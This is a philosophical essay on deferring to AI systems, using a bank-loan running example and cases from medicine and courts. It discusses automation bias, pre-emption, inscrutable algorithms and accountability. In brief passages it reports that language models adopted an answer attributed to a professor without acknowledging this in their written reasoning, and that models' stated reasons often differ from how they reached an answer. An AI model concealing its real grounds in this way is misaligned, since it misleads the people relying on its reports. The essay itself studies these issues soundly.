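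In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) use the example of a theatre director and an actor to examine what makes an unequal relationship work for both sides. The director and actor both want the play to succeed and are suited to their roles. The actor follows reasonable directions, even with some reservations, and the director earns trust by using good judgement and taking responsibility. They then ask how far an AI system could fill either role.

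An AI system takes orders quickly, consistently and politely, and it never tires. Earp and colleagues assume that it has no welfare at stake, though its programmers can give it a goal that reflects the employer's interests. They see a more serious weakness in how it judges orders. Armies expect soldiers to refuse to harm innocent civilians, and a bank should expect an officer to refuse to inflate a baker's turnover. Earp and colleagues think designers can and should build refusals into a system, but these constraints typically bind users and not the designers, and users can often get round them. The system's makers therefore largely set its zone of acceptance, whereas a bank can dismiss an officer who refuses to inflate the figures but can't reprogram the officer to comply.

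It is also unclear whether a rating model accepts orders in Simon's sense, which requires putting aside one's own opinion, because the model has no opinion of the committee's policy. A language model can write an objection to the policy and then apply the policy anyway, which is at least closer to what a reluctant officer does.

Adviser is the easiest role for an AI system to fill, because an adviser mainly has to be worth listening to. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some systems may count as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are better placed than their users to answer certain questions and can help users answer them. Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange replies that we should drop this requirement because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. A critic could instead conclude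 that these systems are very good instruments, like thermometers, and not authorities.

A human adviser also updates advice after giving it. An officer who hears about roadworks a week later will ring the manager. A bank could have an AI agent recheck open applications every night, but the bank would then be deciding which news deserved a second look. Officers also hesitate when a case is beyond their expertise, whereas Lange points out that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. That is truer of a rating model than of a language model, which can write that it is unsure.

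If an AI system tells the loan officer to collect another year's accounts, the officer will probably do it. But Earp and colleagues distinguish authority from mere power or knowledge. They leave open whether authority requires moral responsibility. If it does, they write, an AI system might only be able to act as if it had authority, like a young child giving orders to older siblings, who may play along but are not obliged to obey. They do expect that people may defer to a system that keeps getting things right, and they imagine an AI teacher so capable that pupils and parents come to feel that the pupils ought to hand in their homework when it tells them to.

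Simon would describe the officer's compliance as a case of authority. Raz would ask whether officers do their jobs better when they comply. For Darwall, the system would have authority only if an officer who ignored its instruction were answerable to it, and it is hard to see how that could be true. The officer might well be answerable to the bank. The simplest interpretation is that the bank gives the order and the software delivers it, so an officer who objects needs a person to take the objection to. That person may be hard to find, because AI systems can make it unclear who is in control. Earp and colleagues note that providers may keep more influence than they admit, while the people operating a system take a disproportionate share of the blame when it fails.

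Peer is the most demanding role. Two managers who share a file can each decide parts of it for the other, and either can reopen the other's decisions. Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they are equally well placed to answer a question. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, observe that telling whether two people are peers is already difficult, and that the usual criteria, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply when comparing a person with a machine.

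Peers also need to be open about when they have deferred. The models in Young's experiments often adopted an answer attributed to a professor without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. If a language model reads a file that already contains the manager's opinion, it may agree only because it has deferred to that opinion, and the manager could mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

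### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Raz's idea of pre-emption concerned action, but Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that she defends an authority over belief that genuinely parallels authority over action. Lange considers "AI preemptionism", under which people would replace their own reasons with the output of a system that reliably outperforms them. The main argument for this is the system's track record. If it is right more often than you are, any compromise between its judgement and yours risks making you less accurate.

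Lange rejects this view for three reasons. A system may not have considered something the user knows, but a good record encourages the user to assume it has. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority, and this is harder to notice when software chooses much of what they see. Finally, someone who defers to an unexplained output gives up their own reasons and gets none in return, so a doctor would have a diagnosis without knowing what supported it.

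On Lange's alternative, the total-evidence account, a system's output is a weighty reason that people add to their own. In practice, they should defer by default but hold back, or think again, in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
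- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Suppose the manager correctly predicts whether a business will repay its loan 80% of the time, and the system does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that repayment and default are equally likely beforehand. The system will be right and the manager wrong on 18% of files (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse will be true on 8% (0.1 × 0.8). So they will disagree on 26% of files, and when they do, the system will be right about 69% of the time (0.18/0.26).

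On both accounts, the manager should go with the system here, but with different degrees of confidence. Under strict pre-emption, the manager's own opinion is discarded, so confidence stays at the system's usual 90%. If that opinion counts as evidence, confidence falls to 69%. A bank that would lend without security at 90% confidence might reasonably require it at 69%.

Now suppose the system predicts that the bakery will repay and the manager predicts that it won't. The manager then learns that the council is about to close the road outside the new shop for six months, which could not have been in the system's data. If news like this is four times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right, the odds in the system's favour fall from 18:8 to 18:32, which gives it a 36% probability of being right. On the total-evidence account, the manager should no longer follow the system, but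 under strict pre-emption the manager should still follow it.

The track-record argument holds for arbitrary compromises. A manager who overruled the system in a random half of their disagreements would be right only 85% of the time, compared with 90% for always following it. But a manager can beat 90% by overruling it for good reasons. Suppose a certain kind of news turned up in 40% of the disagreements where the system was wrong and 10% of those where it was right. A manager who overruled the system only on such news would be right 91.4% of the time. In this example, a new fact justifies overruling the system if it is more than 2.25 times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right.

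A defender of pre-emption can accept this by saying that the rating replaces only the reasons the system could take into account. The road closure then still counts, and both accounts support refusing the loan. They would still differ over the manager's original opinion, which came from the same file. Lange's own rule is close to this limited pre-emption, because people following it defer unless something special applies, rather than weighing everything afresh each time. How the rule treats the manager's opinion is also uncertain, because it is unclear whether someone who is right 80% of the time is "comparably reliable" to a system that is right 90% of the time.

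The best argument for a stricter rule is that people may misjudge the exceptions. If the road closure were really only one and a half times likelier when the system was wrong, the system would still be right 60% of the time, and overruling it would be a mistake. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make errors discount its advice even though it has been shown to outperform human judgement.

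However, a strict rule may gradually make managers worse at the job. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, argues that repeated deference is bad to the extent that it replaces deliberation, because people then neither use nor develop their capacity to deliberate. Covaci starts with moral questions but extends the argument to some others. A manager who has adopted the rating on five hundred files may no longer be right 80% of the time, and may not see why a closed road matters.

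### Automation bias and the duty to judge

Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on automated alerts or recommendations despite evidence against them. In a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots using the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

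Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which people don't check the available evidence, and a strong form, in which they see contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Their example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler cases, incorrect advice increased wrong actions by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the error. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this failure to check as a kind of negligence.

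In one study cited for the strong form, by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. In another experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, players decided whether to cooperate with a partner after seeing the partner's previous choices. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

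Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias is a form of epistemic deference, in which people treat the system's judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the system. They argue that this interferes with a duty to judge when the stakes are high. We keep a person in the process to treat the recommendation as open to challenge and to take moral responsibility for the decision. That person owes a justification based on the facts of the case. A doctor who says "I saw signs that the output was wrong, but the system is usually reliable" has given a reason for trusting the system, but that reason is not enough to justify what happened to the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues find a mistake made this way more troubling than the same mistake made by a machine that had openly been given the decision.

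One objection is that such a doctor may be deferring rationally, because they have little confidence in their own opinion and their experience with the system has been good. Jovchevski and colleagues respond with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. The AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with this sort of income, but defers because the system has usually been accurate. If the decision turns out to be wrong, they say, we can fairly call it biased.

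That seems right about this officer, who knew of a specific weakness in the system that affected this applicant, but it doesn't show that following a system against one's own judgement is generally a bias. If the system is right in 69% of its disagreements with the manager, a manager who defers to it will be wrong in nearly a third of them without acting unreasonably. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system clearly outperforms people on something they cannot check.

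The case for a duty to judge is stronger for decisions than for findings. A manager can take the system's estimate of the risk as settled and still judge whether the bank should take that risk with this baker. The manager can then defend the decision with reasons about the bakery, including the system's estimate. This is easier if the system doesn't recommend a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action rather than only supporting the analysis.

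People may also follow a system without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. These judges had not taken the question as settled, so they were protecting themselves more than deferring. Because they were already sceptical, training them to be more so would do little good.

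### When a doctor and a system disagree

Hospitals need to decide what a doctor should do when an AI system's recommendation differs from the doctor's own. Pozzi and colleagues compare three proposals using an imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians. In their example, a 75-year-old arrives at hospital with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of stomach or bowel bleeding. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather monitor the patient closely and give no drugs. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about taking them again.

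One proposal is to defer to the system. Grote and Berens, for example, consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. They think deferring would be reasonable because developers have probably trained the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that deferring gives too little weight to what only the doctor knows, such as how the patient looks and what the patient is afraid of. They also think researchers often exaggerate how well medical AI performs, but their objection doesn't depend on this, because PE-TER is assumed to be as good as the clinicians.

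Another approach is for the doctor to overrule the system. Many guidelines require that a person be able to do this, and the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. These rules establish who may overrule the system but give little guidance on when they should. A manager who overruled the 90% system in every disagreement would be right only 80% of the time, no better than without the system. Overruling can also be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

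Kempt and Nagel propose asking another doctor whenever the first doctor and the system disagree. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and a machine cannot do on equal terms. The bank example partly supports their proposal. If a second manager, also right 80% of the time and making independent errors, decided every disputed file, the bank would be right 92.8% of the time overall. That is better than always following the system, though a second manager would have to review about a quarter of the files. The real gain would be smaller, because two managers with the same training who read the same file will tend to make the same mistakes.

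Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a clot may not be able to wait for another doctor, who might in any case recommend a third treatment. They would rather find out why Dr Parker and PE-TER disagree. The two recommendations may be based on different evidence, give the same evidence different weight, or be meant to prevent different harms. In this case both are cautious, since one guards against another clot and the other against bleeding. Dr Parker might therefore choose a short course of blood thinners, which takes some account of both dangers.

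This is sensible advice for a doctor with time to think, but a compromise isn't always safer than either original option. A short course could expose the patient to bleeding and still fail to prevent a clot. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard procedure for handling every disagreement. Without one, a hospital has less basis for reviewing Dr Parker's decision, just as a credit committee would find it harder to review managers who each used the rating differently.

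Their stronger point is that a rule that calls for a second opinion only after a disagreement treats agreement as safe, even though the doctor and the system may both be wrong. In the bank example, if the manager and the system make independent errors, they are both wrong on 2% of files, or about 3% of the files they agree on. Suppose instead that they tend to make the same mistakes and are both wrong on 8% of files. Their individual accuracy is unchanged and they disagree less often, but about 9% of their agreements are now wrong. A bank could easily cause this by training the system on its managers' past decisions.

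## Acting on deliberation one does not understand

A manager may have good grounds for deferring to the rating and still have no idea why the system rated the bakery as it did. This is troubling even if the system is usually right, because someone who can't follow its reasoning may not notice when it goes wrong. In *Inscrutable Processes* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2021), Ferreira argues that people often do well to act on guidance they don't understand, and that they did so long before there were algorithms.

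A process is inscrutable in this sense if people cannot explain why it reaches one decision rather than another. Some processes are inscrutable because a company or a government keeps their workings secret, which Ferreira regards as a political choice that people can criticise as such. The paper is about systems that weigh more factors than a person can keep track of, and so would stay inscrutable even if their owners published everything.

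### Following guidance without knowing why

Suppose someone asks you to close the door. To follow the request, you need to know which door they mean and that it counts as closed once the latch catches. These are first-order features of the guidance, which determine what counts as following it. The higher-order features concern why the speaker gave it, for example because the room is draughty. You can close the door without knowing about the draught, and closing it may not stop the draught. You could even close the door and then defeat the purpose of the request by opening a window.

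A knowing conformer follows guidance successfully and knows both what to do and what justifies it, while a mere conformer knows only what to do. A manager is a mere conformer if they put the bakery in the high-risk category on the system's recommendation, with no idea what counted against the bakery.

Ferreira uses an "alternative method model" to explain how mere conformity can succeed. A child can avoid a burn by understanding that the stove gets hot and that heat damages skin. A child can also avoid one by remembering that a parent said not to touch the stove. This second child is responding to the parent and not to the heat, but stays just as safe. The model has four parts, which apply to a bank loan as well:

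| Part of the model | The stove | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| A worthwhile practice | Keeping safe in the kitchen | Bank lending to businesses |
| The end to reach in this situation | The child doesn't get burnt | The bank lends to businesses likely enough to repay, and refuses the others |
| The privileged method, which shows why that end is worth reaching | Keep away from the stove because it burns | Establish that the business has good enough prospects for the loan to benefit both sides |
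| An alternative method that reaches the same end | Do as your parents say | Follow a system that compares the application with past loans |

In the loan example, the system rates applicants who have too little financial history for an ordinary credit score. It may learn that customer feedback helps predict whether a small business will have the cash to repay. A manager could do little with a thousand online comments, but the system can weigh them alongside dozens of other factors. If it puts enough applications in the right category, banks and businesses can rely on it even if nobody can explain its ratings.

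An alternative method can be worth following without being a good reason in itself. "My parents told me to" doesn't explain why anyone should avoid a stove, but the advice is worth following because the parents respond to the child's needs. Similarly, a rating is worth following only as far as it tracks repayment. Ferreira also requires the method to reach its end systematically, which excludes lucky guesses.

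The model leaves open whether the system itself uses the privileged method. The system may only be good at matching new applications to old ones, in which case it is a mere conformer too. The bank could then rightly lend to the bakery without anyone having worked out whether a third shop makes sense.

### Courts and committees

Courts often treat a question as settled by someone else's deliberation. Ferreira compares reliance on an opaque algorithm to "avoidance deference", a term from Dotan's *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law* (2019). Dotan writes mainly about how American courts review government agencies' decisions, but illustrates the idea with a school principal, Jane, who asks her assistant Bob to plan a new chemistry laboratory. If Jane reads the plan and agrees with all of it, she isn't deferring, because she would have made the same decision anyway. If she would have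 done it very differently but lets it stand, she shows disagreement deference. If she says she knows nothing about laboratories, or had no time to read the plan, but trusts Bob's judgement, she shows avoidance deference.

These two kinds of deference resemble the two accounts of how to use a rating. When Jane disagrees with the plan, she weighs Bob's expertise against her objections, and any new fact can change her decision, as in Lange's total-evidence account. When she avoids the question, Bob's expertise is her reason not to start weighing, which is close to Raz's idea of pre-emption.

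According to Dotan, even avoidance deference is never absolute. Jane can make exceptions for a plan that breaks the school board's rules or goes far over budget. To do this, she needs to know what a plan should not look like, but not how to design a laboratory. A manager can likewise reject a low-risk rating for a bakery that closed last month, whatever information went into it. But Dotan adds that the less people know about a subject, the more extreme a mistake must be for them to recognise it.

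An institution can also forbid its members to avoid a question. Dotan's typical case of avoidance deference was the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overturned the doctrine in June 2024, so federal courts may no longer defer to agencies in this way (Ballotpedia, *Arguments in favor of judicial deference*). A credit committee could likewise forbid managers to treat a rating as settled.

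Ferreira acknowledges that the comparison with courts has a limit. Jane can ask Bob to explain the plan, but nobody can exchange reasons with an inscrutable algorithm. Ferreira treats this as an extreme case on a range, since company boards and party leaders may also reveal very little about their deliberations. When senior officials remove a head of government behind closed doors, they still take part in the country's political deliberation. That seems true, but it shows only that closed deliberation can settle a question, not that other people do well to accept the result.

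Kirsten Martin's *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2017) describes algorithms as important actors in decisions. Ferreira understands her as suggesting that organisations treat them like committee members, who also make mistakes and do not always share their reasons. The comparison raises the question of who should deal with the mistakes. Ferreira gives a fuller account of Martin's view in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines* (2020). Responsibility shifts to users if they can see and correct an algorithm's errors, and stays with the developers if users can do neither. Martin concludes that designers who prevent people from taking responsibility within a decision should answer for the algorithm's ethical effects.

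Ferreira agrees that developers and their clients should answer for choices such as what data to train a system on and what job to give it. But Martin asks who should catch a bad rating and who is accountable if nobody does, while Ferreira asks what the manager is doing when following one. Martin's comparison treats the manager and the system as separate parties who interact, whereas Ferreira prefers to look at the whole group, whose members follow whichever of them can reach the end. If the system is like a committee member, it is natural to ask what duties come with its role, but that question doesn't arise if the system is just the part of the group that is good at rating loans.

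### Taking part without a plan

Philosophers who study how people act together usually look for a mental link between them, such as a shared intention, a joint commitment or interdependent plans. Ferreira finds no such link between a manager and a machine. The machine has no plans in the relevant sense and lacks the psychology that a joint commitment requires. The manager understands too little of what the machine does to form such an attitude, or to predict its behaviour and plan around it. A manager who goes along with a machine's recommendation makes no joint commitment with it, just as someone who decides to garden if the sun is out makes no commitment with the weather.

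On this view, a system can do some of the deliberating behind a loan without taking part in a shared activity. It may respond to some reasons, and the manager can defer to its answer. But Ferreira's account does not require the system to stand by that answer or respond to challenges to it. The system is part of the deliberation, as the loan officer is, but it is not a full deliberator.

The claim about machines is the less secure part of this argument. Ferreira offers little defence of it, and was writing when GPT-3, an early large language model, was among the most advanced. An AI agent that writes out a series of steps and then follows them at least reopens the question of whether machines have plans.

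Ferreira points out that the same gap appears when everybody involved is human, so the claim about the manager does not depend on what machines are like. For example, a clerk may apply a rule from head office for years without knowing its purpose, and so without any joint commitment with the people who wrote it. The lack of a joint commitment therefore cannot distinguish the system from every human colleague. A more promising difference is that the clerk could ask about the rule and then commit to it, and somebody at head office could defend it.

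Ferreira's 2020 paper fits awkwardly with this. It argues that people and a text-writing program can together form a group agent, using criteria from the philosopher Stephanie Collins that require a group to assign its roles to agents who have each committed to abide by its decisions. A machine that cannot commit itself to anything would not meet them. Ferreira also offers a more cautious version, in which the program is one of the group's material resources. The bank would then be an agent that deliberates partly through its rating system, and only its people would need to commit. This makes the two papers consistent, but the system is then much less like a committee member.

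### Does the process work?

Ferreira assumes that the process succeeds and asks only whether its opacity makes the guidance inappropriate. This is a fair way to isolate the question, but a manager deciding whether to rely on a rating can't assume the process works. Ferreira thinks we can judge an inscrutable process only by its outcomes.

Outcomes can be a poor test of a system when its recommendations help to produce them. Ferreira discusses police forces that search minorities excessively and so find a disproportionate amount of contraband on them, even if they are no more likely than anyone else to be carrying it. A system trained on these records will recommend more searches of the same minorities, which will turn up more contraband and make the system look successful. A bank has a similar problem, because it doesn't usually find out whether the businesses it refused to lend to would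 have repaid.

A system's good record may also depend on a cue that is absent from later cases. Ferreira mentions skin-cancer systems that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers are associated with cancer for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. In effect, the systems were relying on the judgement of the clinicians who had used the rulers. Attia and Mukherjee cite an extreme case in which a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that a misleading cue like this may be absent from the clinic where a model is used. The model's success may then disappear too.

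A bank could easily make the same mistake. Suppose loan officers visit a business twice only when they have doubts about it. A system trained on their files might learn to treat a second visit as a sign of a risky loan. It would work well until head office made second visits compulsory, because a second visit would no longer show that an officer had doubts.

Ferreira uses the ruler to illustrate how mere conformity leaves people poorly equipped to extrapolate. A manager may notice that good reviews help an application, but can't apply this to a new case without knowing how reviews interact with the other factors. A manager who wrongly believes that reviews alone decide the outcome is worse off, and will be too confident about any popular bakery's application.

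But in the ruler case the system itself extrapolated badly, and a doctor who followed it would have repeated the error. A doctor who knew that the diagnosis was based on a ruler would have ignored the diagnosis. So mere conformers have difficulty applying guidance to new cases, and they may also fail to notice when a system has extrapolated badly.

Understanding seems to help most with unfamiliar cases. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models*, an older comparison of algorithms with dermatologists, found that the algorithms did better on most types of skin lesion. On types missing from their training data, however, the algorithms were right 6% of the time and the experts 26%. Current systems may do better, but a bank whose system has a good record on bakeries should still be careful with its first application from a cannabis shop.

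Besides looking at outcomes, researchers can to some extent examine the inside of a system. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) identifies a unit in a skin-disease model that responds to measurement scale bars, and shows that the model treated these bars as a sign of melanoma. Another model, examined in *From What to How* (2025), treated redness as evidence against melanoma. When researchers manipulated the red colouring in the images it was given, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

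Attia and Mukherjee retrained a classifier on images in which they had replaced the skin around the lesion. This cut errors caused by the background nearly fourfold. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the usual score would hardly reflect the change, although the retrained classifier would be safer to use in a new clinic. These methods find particular faults and don't make a whole system understandable. But they mean that inscrutability comes in degrees, and that a bank can look for some faults before they cause losses.

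### What mere conformity costs

Ferreira concedes that mere conformity is second-best, but calls it a positive good and denies that it involves a trade-off. If people acted only on reasoning they understood, they could reach only the ends they could work out for themselves. By also following a good process that they don't understand, they can reach other ends too. If they follow a bad process, they fail, but Ferreira thinks they were not equipped to do better without it.

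One objection is that following a bad process can be worse than doing nothing. Ferreira replies that the reverse is just as easy to imagine, and that people can at least reform a process that already exists. But a bank can estimate which is worse, because it knows roughly what it loses by refusing a sound business and by lending to a bad one. It also has managers who can judge applications for themselves. A manager who is right 80% of the time unaided would do worse by following a system that is right 70% of the time.

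The argument also assumes that relying less on the process would not improve people's understanding. Ferreira considers the worry that a community may suffer from depending on processes it doesn't understand, but answers that this makes no difference because people would otherwise have to rely on what they know. But if Covaci is right about repeated deference, people who had to work things out for themselves might know more.

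Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in ordinary years but only 65% of the time in unusual years, and one year in ten is unusual. Managers who keep in practice are right 80% of the time in any year, and managers who have long relied on the system are right 60% of the time. A bank that always follows the system will be right 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 80% if it relied on practised managers alone. If it kept its managers in practice and let them take over in unusual years, it would be right 89% of the time. In this example, mere conformity is well worth having, but it is 1.5 percentage points less accurate than following the system only in ordinary years.

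To prevent that loss, the managers would have to spend time on files that the system could have rated. They would also have to recognise the unusual year when it came. How much skill people lose by relying on a system is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the kind of work.

Some of the harm may fall on people who never chose to rely on the system. Vallor warns in *Thinking outside the box* that opaque systems could shrink the "space of moral reasons", roughly the shared practice of giving and asking for moral reasons. Milano and Prunkl (2025) argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that profiling can deprive people of the resources they need to make sense of their experiences. For example, a baker whom the bank refuses without explanation may not realise that it has treated other bakers the same way.

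Ferreira's better reply is that mere conformity can lead to understanding. If people had to understand a practice fully before taking part, they would have no way to learn it. Children, for example, obey rules about hot things before they understand the reason for them. A practice is also more robust if it doesn't depend on everyone understanding it.

This is convincing about children, whose parents can explain the danger later. But a manager who has followed ten thousand unexplained ratings may be no closer to knowing what a sound bakery looks like. A practice that can survive widespread ignorance can also continue after it has stopped working. If reliance does reduce what managers know, they will recognise only the more extreme mistakes, as Dotan observed, and will be less able to make exceptions when they should.

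Ferreira accepts that mere conformity is not enough when the purpose of a practice includes understanding, as it does in education and perhaps in legal judgements. Whether conformity is enough therefore depends on how we describe the practice. An accurate rating is enough if the purpose of lending is only to fund businesses that will repay, but if the bank also owes the baker a reason, someone must be able to explain the rating.

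### Systems that give reasons

*Responsibility and Automated Decision Making*, a 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, compares a human financial adviser with a computer system. A loan applicant can ask the adviser for reasons and, if the reasons are poor, complain to a supervisor or regulator. The applicant probably can't ask the system for its reasons. But a manager can now ask a language model why it recommended refusing a bakery's loan application, get a fluent answer, and follow up with a question about the bakery's rent. So these systems no longer fit Ferreira's description of algorithms that nobody can exchange reasons with.

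They may still be inscrutable because, as the experiments on written reasoning suggest, a model's stated reasons often don't reflect how it reached its answer. Explanations of image classifiers have a similar problem. They are often maps that highlight the parts of the image that contributed most to the result. According to Attia and Mukherjee, these maps are least reliable on the images where the model is already wrong, which is when a doctor most needs them. Their method therefore changes each image too slightly for a person to see and checks whether the highlighted area moves. A manager could similarly resubmit the bakery's file with the pages in a different order and compare the reasons.

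Ferreira's distinction between ignorance and error implies that a false reason can be worse than none. A manager who knows that they don't understand the ratings will be wary of generalising from them. If the model's explanation wrongly attributes the bakery's poor rating to its rent, the manager may start advising other applicants to look for cheaper premises.

But a model's reasons can be useful even if they don't describe how it reached its answer. Suppose its memo says that the bakery would have only £300 a month left after paying the new rent and the loan, and that replacing an oven would use up a year's surplus. The manager can check the lease and the accounts, and ask the baker how old the ovens are. If the figures are right, the manager knows what justifies a refusal and is a knowing conformer, even though the model is still opaque. If the memo says only that the application resembles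 past loans that failed, the manager is still merely conforming.

A manager can come to understand the case for a system's recommendation from a memo that sets it out, even if the system itself remains inscrutable. Ferreira's loan example doesn't show this, because the system there supplies only a risk category. To understand the case, though, the manager has to check the memo's reasoning and look for anything important it left out. A busy manager may instead read the memo, find it plausible and sign, which is still mere conformity even if it feels like understanding.

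## Why accountability may depend on commitment

Suppose the manager skims the system's memo, finds it plausible and signs, and the bakery fails within a year. The credit committee asks why the bank made the loan. The manager can repeat the memo's reasons or say that the system is usually right, but neither answer seems to defend the manager's own decision. One explanation is that people can account only for what they have committed themselves to, and the manager committed to nothing beyond signing. If so, a system that cannot commit itself to anything could pass a decision along a hierarchy but could not answer for it.

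### Actors and forums

Accountability needs a narrower definition here than it usually has in politics. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about European governance, compares the popular idea to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and instead defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court or an audit office.

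When the committee reviews the bakery's loan, the manager sends the file, and the committee asks why the rent looked affordable and then judges whether lending was reasonable. A lower lending limit or public embarrassment would count as a consequence, even though neither is a formal punishment. Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes bad practice and leaves parliament to act. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

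This definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. A bank that publishes its refusal rates is transparent, but no particular forum is questioning it. A bank that consults bakers before it sets a policy invites participation. Control is also broader than accountability. The committee controls managers when it gives them orders, but holds them to account only when they have to explain and justify what they did.

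Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) reports Floridi and Sanders's view that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that AI systems cannot be sanctioned, because nobody can sue them, imprison them or make them feel remorse. Under Bovens's definition, deleting a system that never had to justify anything is control, not accountability, whether or not deletion counts as a sanction.

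A forum may also struggle to find the right actor, because many people can contribute to a decision. Bovens describes four ways to deal with this "problem of many hands". First, a regulator can hold the whole bank accountable and fine it. Second, it can start at the top, so that the chief executive answers to the regulator, the manager to head office and the officer to the manager. Everyone in the middle of that chain is an actor to those above and a forum to those below. Third, a forum can hold any member answerable for everything the group does, which Bovens thinks suits only small bodies such as cabinets. Fourth, it can judge each person on their own contribution, as a medical tribunal judges a doctor. Bovens considers this the fairest approach when punishment is at stake.

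An actor can satisfy one forum without satisfying another. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which Grant and Keohane found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Jeremy Waldron calls accountability to those who delegate a task "agent accountability", because they are checking how their agent performed it. The people affected appeal instead to general standards of right and wrong. A branch manager could likewise fully satisfy the credit committee without giving the baker an answer.

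### Character, reasons and blame

Bovens describes an institution. Moral philosophers are more interested in what must be true of a person before we can fairly ask them to answer for something. They distinguish three ideas that people tend to conflate when they use the word "responsible".

Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A decision is attributable to someone if it expresses their values and judgement. Gary Watson linked this to what he called "aretaic appraisal", the assessment of people's virtues and vices as shown in what they think and do. Someone is answerable for a decision if others can fairly ask for their reasons, and liable to blame if it would be fair to resent or punish them for it. Shoemaker calls liability to blame "accountability", which is confusing because Bovens uses that word for a different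 relation.

If a manager refuses the bakery a loan in a curt two-line letter, the refusal may show that the manager is timid. The committee may ask why the manager thought the loan too risky, and the baker may resent the contempt in the letter. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, these are assessments of character, judgement and regard for others, and a person may be open to one and not another. Lechterman gives the example of someone who commits a crime after sustained psychological trauma. The act was theirs and they meant harm, but it may be unfair to blame them fully.

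In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. Unlike height or heartbeat, most of people's beliefs, fears and omissions are open to this demand because they generally reflect what people take to be good reasons, even if they have never thought about those reasons.

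Shoemaker's counterexample is a serial killer's mother who cannot stop caring about him although she judges him worthless. Her love reveals a great deal about her, but asking her to justify it seems pointless. Smith replies that her love rests on reasons, such as their years together, since a mother who had given the boy up at birth would probably not feel it. Smith admits to seeing no rational way to settle their disagreement over such cases.

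A bank can leave that dispute open, because Smith and Shoemaker agree that someone may owe an answer without deserving blame. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain how an answer can prevent blame. A manager who offers a justification denies any fault, arguing that the loan was a sensible risk and the bakery was unlucky. A manager who offers an excuse admits fault but shows that blame would be unfair, for example by conceding that they should have known about the baker's other debts but showing that someone had forged the credit report. If the manager can offer neither, the committee may blame them.

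### Four kinds of commitment

The idea that accountability depends on commitment is hard to assess until we know what a commitment is. The word has at least four uses that matter here.

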